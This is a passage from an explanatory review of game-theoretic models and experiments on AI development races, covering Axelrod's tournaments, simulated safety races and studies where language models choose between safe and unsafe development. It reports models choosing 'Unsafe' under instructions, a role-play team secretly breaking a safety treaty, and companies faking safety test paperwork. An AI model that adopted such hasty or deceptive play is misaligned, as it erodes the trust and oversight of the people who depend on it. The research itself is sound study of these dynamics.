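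Past leads have also been short. Aschenbrenner notes that Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later, and that a Chinese model roughly matched GPT-4 a little over a year after GPT-4's release. He cites these cases to warn Americans against complacency, but they also suggest that a developer that takes the lead can expect its rivals to catch up. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds his account more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The review therefore supports his view of how fast AI would advance more than his view of how states would respond.

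Even a lasting lead might leave the loser able to retaliate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single attack. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a state that won the AI race would still have to reckon with its nuclear rivals, and the game between them would go on. A company that lost its customers and best researchers would have no comparable way to retaliate. So a decisive moment seems more likely between companies than between nuclear powers, though the winning company would still have to deal with governments.

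A false belief in a decisive lead can have the same effects as a real lead. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that a state might attack because it fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if no technology could do so. Companies can also be mistaken about the prize. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* calls the windfall expected for the first company to reach AGI an illusion, but also reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has told investors that its potential market is worth $28.5 trillion. About 80% of that comes from business applications, although the world spends only $5–6 trillion on information technology and software. Developers with such expectations will act as if the prize were real. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a similar point.

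### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

Fear of a shared disaster influenced at least one winner-take-all race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts how American scientists working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such chance. He later said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculations came out slightly below that, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the risk so precisely, so the limit may have restrained the project less than it seemed to.

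His model shows how competition weakens this kind of deterrent. Each player chooses how powerful to make a technology, and the most powerful version determines the risk for everyone. As a small advantage in power becomes more decisive, the players become more reckless. Beyond a certain point, they all impose as few limits as possible, even if they fear catastrophe far more than they value victory.

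Other models support the idea of deterrence. Root finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could make cooperation possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard makes a firm prefer pacing even if its rival would never retaliate.

These results differ largely because the models behind them make different assumptions about whether one more racer adds to the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a rival is going to accelerate anyway, a country can't reduce that cost by holding back, so the cost doesn't affect its decision. If the rival is holding back, a country that accelerates brings the cost on itself, and a large enough cost will deter it from accelerating. The claim that a shared catastrophe has no effect therefore fits a race already under way, but is too strong when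 applied to whether rivals who are both holding back will start one.

### Short leads in a fast race

The dispute depends on how long a lead would last, how suddenly it would come and who would be harmed by the disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model of three labs to estimate how much some of these factors matter. The labs advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that at full speed this advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize.

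| Conditions | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival is twice as decisive | 15 | 81% |
| Baseline race | 18 | 75% |
| Early arrival is half as decisive | 29 | 49% |
| Each lab bears all the hazard it adds, instead of a third | 37 | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 55 | 12% |
| A common limit binds all three labs | 69 | 6% |

In the baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. That is far from winner-take-all, yet the labs race at full speed. A race may therefore be dangerous without a decisive moment, as long as the leader has a moderate advantage and the hazard falls mostly on others. But Gan set the value of arriving early to make the labs race at the speed he had assumed, so his figures can't show how decisive real leads are. Each lab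 also chooses one level of research for the whole period, so it can't punish a rival for speeding up.

The scenario weakens the argument that short leads are harmless. The labs take about 15 months to get halfway along Gan's scale of capability and only three months to cover the rest, so a lab three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. Gaps of a few months mattered little when ChatGPT appeared, but they could matter a great deal if progress accelerated this sharply. This seems to be the best argument for expecting a decisive moment, though it rests on a forecast and assumes that the laggard can't copy the leader's discoveries. Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common limit, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its research. In practice, companies publish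 late and keep some research private.

Developers can hold back even if they think a decisive moment is possible. In the worked example, restraint survives as long as each developer thinks a breach has less than an 8% chance of winning the prize and trusts its rivals to think the same. Governments could lower that chance by making a lead less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances in military AI, whatever course the technology takes. A country that could do so would have less reason to race out of fear and could still retaliate if it fell behind.

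## Computer tournaments and simulated populations

Theory can show which outcomes patient rivals could sustain, but a player also needs to know what to do against an opponent whose strategy is unknown. To find out, Axelrod invited people to write computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran the programs against each other.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

The first tournament had 14 entries, mostly from people who had published on game theory, and Axelrod added a program that chose at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that never did would get 200. Tit for Tat, the simplest program, won with an average of 504 points a game by copying its opponent's last move.

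Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect, or at least not before the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, averaging 472 to 504 points. The best of the others averaged 401. Entrants knew that every game would last 200 rounds, so by backward induction they should all have defected from the start, but most ignored this reasoning and did better as a result.

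For the second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants his analysis of the first and did not tell them how many rounds each game would last. The rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99654. In practice, he drew five game lengths at random beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. He received 62 entries from six countries, submitted by people ranging from professors to a ten-year-old.

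Tit for Tat narrowly won again, averaging 434.7 points a game to the runner-up's 433.9. Unbroken cooperation would have earned 453. Nice programs took 14 of the top 15 places but only one of the bottom 15.

Some entrants wrongly concluded from the first tournament that a more forgiving program would do better in the second. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. A program called Tester defected in the first round and, if its opponent didn't retaliate, went on to defect every other round. Tit for Two Tats never punished Tester because it never defected twice in a row.

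### Winning a tournament without winning a match

Tit for Tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than its opponent has. It also can't lose by more than 5 points. A player gains on its opponent only when it defects while the other cooperates, by 5 points each time, and an opponent can do this to Tit for Tat at most once more than Tit for Tat does it in return.

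If two Tit for Tat players and one permanent defector play each other for 200 rounds, the defector wins both its matches by 204 points to 199 but comes last overall with 408. The Tit for Tat players finish with 799 each, because they also earn 600 each from their match with each other.

Axelrod attributes Tit for Tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. It is retaliatory, so programs like Tester gain little by testing it. It is forgiving, returning to cooperation as soon as its opponent does. The grim trigger, which never forgives, scored lowest of the nice programs in the first tournament. Tit for Tat is also clear, so an opponent can work out that exploiting it won't help. This last trait is an argument for AI developers to state in advance how they would respond if a rival rushed.

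Tit for Tat's forgiveness makes cheating harder to deter. A rival can alternate between defecting and cooperating, scoring 5 points and then 0 instead of 3 each round. The rival gains from this if the discount factor is below 2/3. The unforgiving grim trigger deters every kind of cheating once the discount factor reaches 0.5, so cooperation under Tit for Tat requires more patient players.

Axelrod also simulated a population in which each program's share grew or shrank every generation according to its score against the current mix of programs. Harrington, the only program in the second tournament's top 15 that wasn't nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. It declined as those programs died out, and was extinct by the thousandth generation. Tit for Tat was then the most common program and still growing fastest.

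Cooperation can even start in a population of permanent defectors. With a discount factor of 0.9, a defector gets 10 points from a match with another defector. A Tit for Tat player gets 9 from a defector but 30 from another Tit for Tat player, so it does better than the defectors if at least 5% of its matches are with other Tit for Tat players. The result is less encouraging for AI because it depends on separate two-player matches, in which no outsider can reduce what two cooperators gain from each other. Two careful AI developers still have to compete with a hasty third, which can take customers from both.

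### The truces in the trenches

Axelrod's main historical case is the "live and let live" system on the Western Front, which he takes from the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters. Some truces began when both sides stopped shooting at mealtimes, and others began in heavy rain and continued when the weather improved. Commanders soon suppressed open agreements, so soldiers relied on unspoken ones. Each side left the other's ration wagons alone because it needed its own to get through.

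German snipers showed the British the threat they posed by firing at cottage walls until they had cut a hole. After a real attack, the other side might fire back two or three shots for every one it received. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and those leaving explained the local understandings to their replacements. Ashworth estimated that the system operated in about a third of British tours in the trenches.

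Headquarters wanted the fighting to continue but couldn't tell who was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land. The truces collapsed when commanders began ordering raids, which couldn't be faked because they produced either prisoners or casualties. Anyone checking an AI company's safety work faces a similar problem, since a company can produce paperwork for tests it barely carried out.

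Axelrod treats each sector as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. He assumes that a battalion gained by killing enemy soldiers even if the other side held its fire, because a weaker enemy would be less dangerous in the next big battle. Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, since holding fire immediately reduced their own risk. In a post on Good Authority, he adds that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get soldiers to shoot, and that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same criticism in 1986.

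Gelman's objection is strong, because Axelrod asserts that soldiers would have gained by shooting but doesn't document it. The displays of marksmanship suggest that fear of retaliation still mattered, but it would also matter in a Stag Hunt, where soldiers would hold their fire as long as they trusted the other side to do the same. Similarly, if AI companies all test thoroughly for a few years, the reason could be that they fear how rivals would respond if they didn't, or that thorough testing is good business.

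The objection matters more because simulations of this kind have little other support from real cases. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, finds practically no successful empirical applications of them in more than 30 years. A tournament can show which strategies survive with a given set of opponents and payoffs, but running more simulations can't show whether real soldiers or companies face the same ones.

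### How a mistake becomes a feud

Programs in Axelrod's tournaments always made the move they intended and always saw what their opponent had done, but AI developers can't count on either. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts point out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that a team might make an honest mistake in its safety process and set off lasting retaliation.

Suppose A and B both play Tit for Tat and are cooperating when A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second accident can restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If the game lasts long enough, the players spend equal time in all four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round, however rare the accidents are.

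Generous Tit for Tat avoids this by sometimes overlooking a defection. If it forgives 10% of the time, an accidental defection between two such players starts a feud that lasts ten rounds on average. If it forgives a third of the time, the feud lasts three rounds on average. Forgiving much more often would let rivals exploit it. Suppose a very patient rival defects every other round against a player that forgives with probability q. The rival gets 5 points when it defects and an average of 3q when it cooperates. Steady cooperation would earn it 3 points every round, so alternating scores higher when q is above 1/3.

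A second remedy is win-stay, lose-shift, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied in 1993. A player repeats its last move if it got 5 or 3 points and switches if it got 1 or 0. If two such players are cooperating and one defects by accident, it gets 5 and defects again, while its opponent gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both get 1 point in that round, so both return to cooperating in the next.

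That punishment is too mild to deter defection in the developers' game. A player that deliberately defects gains 2 points and loses 2 in the next round, so defecting leaves it better off at any discount factor below 1. A player that always defects averages 3 points a round against this strategy, as much as it would get from cooperating, because its opponent keeps switching back to cooperation.

How much errors matter depends on the other players. When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misreading each move, Tit for Tat still won. But when Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing each intended move, Tit for Tat finished outside the top ten (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). They add that this is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have planned for errors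 if the rules had mentioned them.

AI developers have a strong reason to forgive some of their rivals' lapses, because careful companies have accidents too. A rival could respond to a first incident by asking for an explanation, and retaliate only if a pattern emerged. But a company that overlooked more than about a third of its rival's lapses would give that rival a reason to commit more.

### Extortion

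In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of strategies that can extort an opponent. These "zero-determinant" strategies force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the opponent does. One of them, with the payoffs used here, cooperates with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Chance of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 |
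| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's average score per round exceeds 1 point by twice as much as its opponent's does. An opponent that always defects gets 1 point a round. One that always cooperates gets 2.25, while the extortioner gets 3.5. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, even though it scores less than the extortioner. An AI company could do the same by regularly skipping tests and retaliating enough that anyone who protested would end up worse off.

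Extortion works less well in a population. When two extortioners meet, each would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both end up with 1 point a round. An opponent can also refuse to give in, as Tit for Tat does, and then neither outscores the other by much. Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies and their competitors to Axelrod's second tournament. A generous strategy related to the extortionate ones came first, and Tit for Tat came fourth.

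### What happens when the field changes

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive. Knight and colleagues got them working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles Tit for Tat but can end cycles of retaliation, won another 31%. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so Borufsen's program might have won if the random choices had been different. The original runner-up fell to 12th after the researchers fixed an error in its code, although they don't know whether the error affected Axelrod's own results.

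Tit for Tat is hard to beat as long as most of its opponents come from the second tournament. When Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of up to four strategies from a set of 209 newer ones, Tit for Tat won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added. Many entrants in the second tournament had read about Tit for Tat's first victory and designed their programs to cooperate with it. On average, programs in that tournament cooperated 75% of the time.

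When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 strategies together, Tit for Tat did not make the top 16. Borufsen's program, in 16th place, was the best of the original entries. Researchers had used computers to train most of the leading strategies, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents, contrary to Axelrod's advice not to be too clever.

Entrants can also work together. A 2004 tournament had 233 entries, 60 of them from a team at Southampton University. The team designed its programs to recognise each other, and most of them gave up points to help a chosen few, which took the top three places.

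To test how much the rules matter, Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran 45,686 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies, varying the length of the games, the error rate and the chance of ending. Tit for Tat had its best results in games of fixed length without errors, but even there it typically finished about a third of the way down the rankings. In games with a random ending, strategies that mostly defect did best once the chance of ending reached about 10% a round.

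That is much sooner than the folk theorems might suggest, since a 10% chance of ending still gives a discount factor of 0.9. But a threat such as the grim trigger works only if players retaliate, and many strategies in a mixed field don't. In a game that lasts ten rounds on average, a permanent defector gets 14 points against a Tit for Tat player and 50 against one that always cooperates. Tit for Tat gets 30 against either. Defecting therefore scores higher once 44% of opponents never retaliate. At a 50% chance of ending, it scores higher if any of them never retaliate. A patient AI developer may still cut corners if it expects most of its rivals not to retaliate.

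### Tournaments between language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of this kind. The main tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. The prompt gave the models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and instructed them to maximise their total score. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them.

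The two companies' models responded very differently to a shorter shadow of the future.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the discount factor is only 0.25, which is too low for any threat to sustain steady cooperation. In that setting, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 copies to 16, while the OpenAI model cooperated more than ever and died out by the third phase. When the chance of ending was 25%, no strategy gained or lost any copies.

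In a further tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, the same two models faced Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a player that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. All three language models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Gemini's cooperation rate therefore varied with its opponents as well as with the chance of ending.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning, because uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers less useful. Their evidence includes nearly 32,000 explanations written by the models, which often discussed how long the match might last. This evidence is only partly convincing, because defecting in short games is standard textbook advice that the models may have memorised. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that companies have since replaced. The most durable finding is that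 two models with identical instructions can value the future very differently, so a company that delegates decisions to an AI agent can't assume that it will respond to threats as a rival's agent would.

### Simulated AI races

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applied these methods to AI development. In its model, developers race to complete a number of steps towards "AI supremacy" in some field. Each step earns a benefit of 4, which rivals share if they are level, and working safely costs 1. An unsafe developer is typically 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which is shared if rivals tie.

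A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. If it is unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2. Others may also discover unsafe work at any step, and the developer then loses that step's benefit. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest are conditionally safe, meaning they play Tit for Tat. In a population of 100, developers tend to copy those that earn more, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random.

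In a race of 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 a step and the other payoffs are minor. If two safe developers share the prize and each earns 1 per unit of time, unsafe developers earn 1.5 before allowing for disaster, because they finish sooner.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 3(1 − p) | 1.5(1 − p) |

When the disaster risk, p, is above 33%, developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe. But safety spreads through the population only if it earns more than unsafe development when half the rivals are safe and half are not, which requires p to be above 78%. Between these values, developers end up in an unsafe race that leaves them all worse off. Han and colleagues found that 81% of developers were always unsafe at a disaster risk of 75%, but almost none were at 90%.

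At a risk of 75%, the race is a Stag Hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival earns 1 by being safe and 0.75 by being unsafe. Safety still loses, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. To choose safety in a single race, a developer would need to be at least 60% confident that its rival was safe.

Conditional safety doesn't help in the short race, even though a hundred steps leave plenty of time to retaliate. A developer that is careful for even one step falls behind an unsafe rival, and matching the rival's speed afterwards doesn't close the gap. More competitors make this worse, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe.

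In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so the income from each step matters far more. At the same 75% risk of disaster, always-unsafe developers made up only 13% to 20% of the population in two examples. Unconditional safety did better than conditional safety when detection was good, but conditional safety did better when unsafe work was hard to detect, because conditionally safe developers lost out to an unsafe rival for only one step.

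Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs outside rewards and penalties, while reciprocity may be enough in a long one. They also warn that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could make developers less careful, since developers act on how close they think the prize is. Their warning against overregulating when p is below 33% is less persuasive, because the model counts only the developers' earnings and leaves out the harm a disaster might do to others.

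The simulation is weak evidence of what real companies would do in a short race. Its developers learn by racing many times and copying the winners, whereas a real race to AI supremacy might happen only once, among a handful of companies, and leave the losers no chance to try another strategy. Those companies would have to decide by reasoning about each other in advance. People may not reason as these programs do, so researchers in 2026 put human players into a simulated AI race. Copying success is more plausible in the long race, where companies release many products and can see whether careful or hasty rivals are doing better.

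## Experiments with people and language models

Economists test these theories by paying volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma. They can lengthen or shorten the shadow of the future and see whether people behave differently, which nobody can do with real companies.

### Random endings and fixed endings

Dal Bó recruited 390 students in Los Angeles, who played anonymously through computers and earned $19 each on average. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued. The chance of another round was zero, 50% or 75%, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, students knew that each game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. If people cooperated only because a game was long, both kinds of session would have produced the same results.

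Students cooperated more when the ending was random. The table gives the share who cooperated in each round of the longest games, leaving out each student's first three games.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

In games of a single round, about 10% cooperated, so students treated a known last round much like a single encounter.

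Small differences in payoffs mattered too. Dal Bó used two versions of the dilemma. Steady cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.54 in the first and 0.45 in the second, by the grim trigger formula. When the chance of another round was 50%, both students cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. The theory correctly predicted which version would produce more cooperation, but most students didn't cooperate even when an equilibrium allowed it.

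Cooperation in the four-round games declined gradually, although backward induction implies there should have been none. Earlier experiments with ten-round games found the same pattern. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reanalysed past experiments and ran a new one to see how practice changes behaviour. Participants learned to cooperate up to a certain round and defect after it, and with experience they began defecting earlier. AI companies approaching a decisive release would have no such practice, so they might hold back for longer than backward induction implies. Their restraint would probably still be weakest just before the release.

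### How risky it is to cooperate first

The grim trigger formula shows whether a developer should stay careful if it is sure that its rival is doing the same, but at the start of a game it can't be sure. Suppose each developer either follows the grim trigger or is always hasty. With the payoffs used so far and a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that starts out careful instead of hasty gains 16 points if its rival follows the grim trigger and loses 1 if its rival is always hasty. It should start out careful if it thinks the chance that its rival follows the grim trigger is at least 1/17, or about 6%.

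For any discount factor δ above 0.5, the confidence it needs is

(1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

This is 50% at a discount factor of 0.6 and 100% at 0.5. At 0.5, mutual care is therefore an equilibrium, but even a slight doubt about the rival makes haste the better choice.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested whether this risk explains who cooperates. In the experiment, 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. A student who defected alone got 50 points, one who cooperated alone got 12, and two defectors got 25 each. The payoff for mutual cooperation and the chance of another round varied between sessions.

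| Chance of another round | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Confidence needed to cooperate first | Students who cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | Never worthwhile | 10% |
| 75% | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 50% | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 50% | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 75% | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 75% | 48 | 16% | 85% |

Cooperation rose as the required confidence fell, with one exception among the riskier games. The margin by which the discount factor exceeds the minimum for cooperation predicts behavior less well. That margin was 0.42 in the fourth row and 0.35 in the fifth, yet students cooperated much more in the fifth.

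Experience widened the differences. In their earliest games, 29% of students started by cooperating when cooperation was not an equilibrium, 31% when it was an equilibrium but needed more than 50% confidence, and 47% when it needed less. After about 110 rounds, these figures were 6%, 22% and 71%. Even under the favourable conditions, cooperation fell between the first game and the last in three of nine sessions.

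Students also learned from the partners they happened to meet. If a student's last partner had started by cooperating, the student was 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to start the next game that way. A few early experiences can therefore push a group towards cooperation or away from it, even when the payoffs are the same. Similarly, an AI company might be slow to try restraint again if its rivals rushed ahead the first time.

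The payoff for taking care alone does not appear in the grim trigger formula, but it strongly affects this risk. With a discount factor of 0.6, the confidence a careful developer needs is 50% if it gets nothing when its rival rushes. That would rise to 80% if it lost 3 points and fall to 33% if it gained half a point. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo in which changing this payoff changed how much people cooperated. Governments could raise the payoff by favouring companies with thorough safety tests when buying AI systems. A company would then lose less by being the first to slow down, even if the policy didn't punish its rivals.

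### Mistakes and strangers

In these experiments, each player saw exactly what the other had done. When Aoyagi and Fréchette gave players only a noisy public signal, cooperation fell as the noise increased.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people cope with such errors. In some of their games, a computer reversed each intended choice with a probability of one in sixteen or one in eight, and the other player saw only the result. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate after a single defection, and many were also forgiving. Tit for Two Tats did badly in Axelrod's second tournament because it was lenient, but that tournament had no such errors.

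People also cooperate more when they keep the same partner. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs with a 90% chance of another round, 55% of choices were cooperative when pairs stayed together, but only 6% when players changed partners after every round. However, Camera and Casari found in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future* that groups of anonymous strangers can sustain cooperation, and that some arrangements for monitoring and punishment significantly increase it. The leading AI companies are closer to fixed partners than to strangers, since there are few of them and they know who the others are.

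### An AI race with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited paid volunteers online and paired them as rival technology companies. Each pair ran one race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

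The winner, but not the loser, could then lose all its earnings from the race. The chance was proportional to how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A single round of this race is a Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma, because choosing Unsafe has no penalty until the race ends. Both players get more points in the round when both are unsafe than when both are safe. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 points and the other gets 0.6.

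Fernández Domingos and Han registered two sets of predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

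The lack of any difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% is surprising because the incentives differ so much. At 60%, a player who must choose once between always being safe and always being unsafe should choose safety only if at least 68% confident that the rival will too. At 90%, 3% confidence is enough. The measure that explained the New York students' choices would therefore predict far more care at 90%.

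Inexperience is a likely reason. The online players ran only one race each, and in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, a higher chance of another round did not reliably increase cooperation in students' first games, but clearly did after practice. If so, the result is bad news for AI safety, because companies might also get only one attempt at a decisive race. Making unsafe development more dangerous for them might then change their behaviour less than theory predicts.

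The rules also made losing unusually attractive when the risk was high. In a nine-round race with a 90% risk, a player who chooses safe once and unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind a rival that always chooses unsafe. The losing player keeps about 17 points, while the winner's expected score is only about 12 given the risk. In a real AI disaster, coming second might not protect the loser.

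### What the players reacted to

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, which roughly doubled the odds in their main analyses. Players who began the race with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later, although this link was weaker.

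A reaction like this supports the basic mechanism of repeated games, but it can also spread haste from one company to another when nobody means to punish anyone.

The effect may be smaller than the main analyses suggest. Some pairs played less safely than others throughout the race, so a player's choice can match the rival's last one without being a response to it. With the preregistered method, which partly adjusts for these differences, the estimated increase in the odds is about a third, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

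The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker still. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect. A better test would randomly assign players to be ahead or behind.

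The experiment also tests simulations of the race. With typical settings, an evolutionary model of this race predicts unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's choices varied much less with the maximum risk. The model came close to them only when its simulated players had a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switched strategies at random. This is a reason to doubt the sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe races in such simulations.

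### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, compares seven language models with the people in that experiment. Each model played against copies of itself under the same rules, without knowing when the race would end.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
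| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but the models were less varied than people. The researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. It responded to danger much more sharply than people did, which was sensible because two players who always choose Unsafe at the lowest risk do slightly better than two who never do.

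A rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the two companies best predicted those of GPT-5-nano. In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so the rate did not rise steadily as competitors were added. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of companies.

Instructions had a much larger effect. Describing the executive in charge as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. Following an instruction is different from having a trait, but the comparison shows how much an AI agent's restraint could depend on a sentence written by its owner.

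It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers gave a detailed test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its rate of unsafe choices also ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. The researchers did not give the main test to the seven models in the comparison, so some of the differences between them could reflect errors in following the game.

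### Role-playing a race between companies and states

Players in a role-playing game can negotiate, spy and break promises, which they can't do when they only choose between two buttons. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. On each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either secret. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that transforms society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

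When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. Those close to the most advanced AI either left safety until the end or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Deception was common. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty to finish all safety research before advancing, then carries on in secret. Teams often made hurried agreements near the end of a session and then broke them, which led to cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes. In quite a few sessions, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it winning.

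The late betrayals resemble the fall in cooperation before a known last round. The format may partly explain them, since a team that breaks a treaty just before the game ends has no later dealings to protect. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

This is useful evidence about how agreements might fail, but not about how often. Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their findings on the reflections of three organisers who helped design the game, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The designers built in the assumption that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. At least 39 sessions included someone who worked in AI or AI governance, or was training to do so. The players were therefore more like real decision-makers than most students are, but many already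 had firm ideas about how an AI race would go.

### How far the results apply to companies

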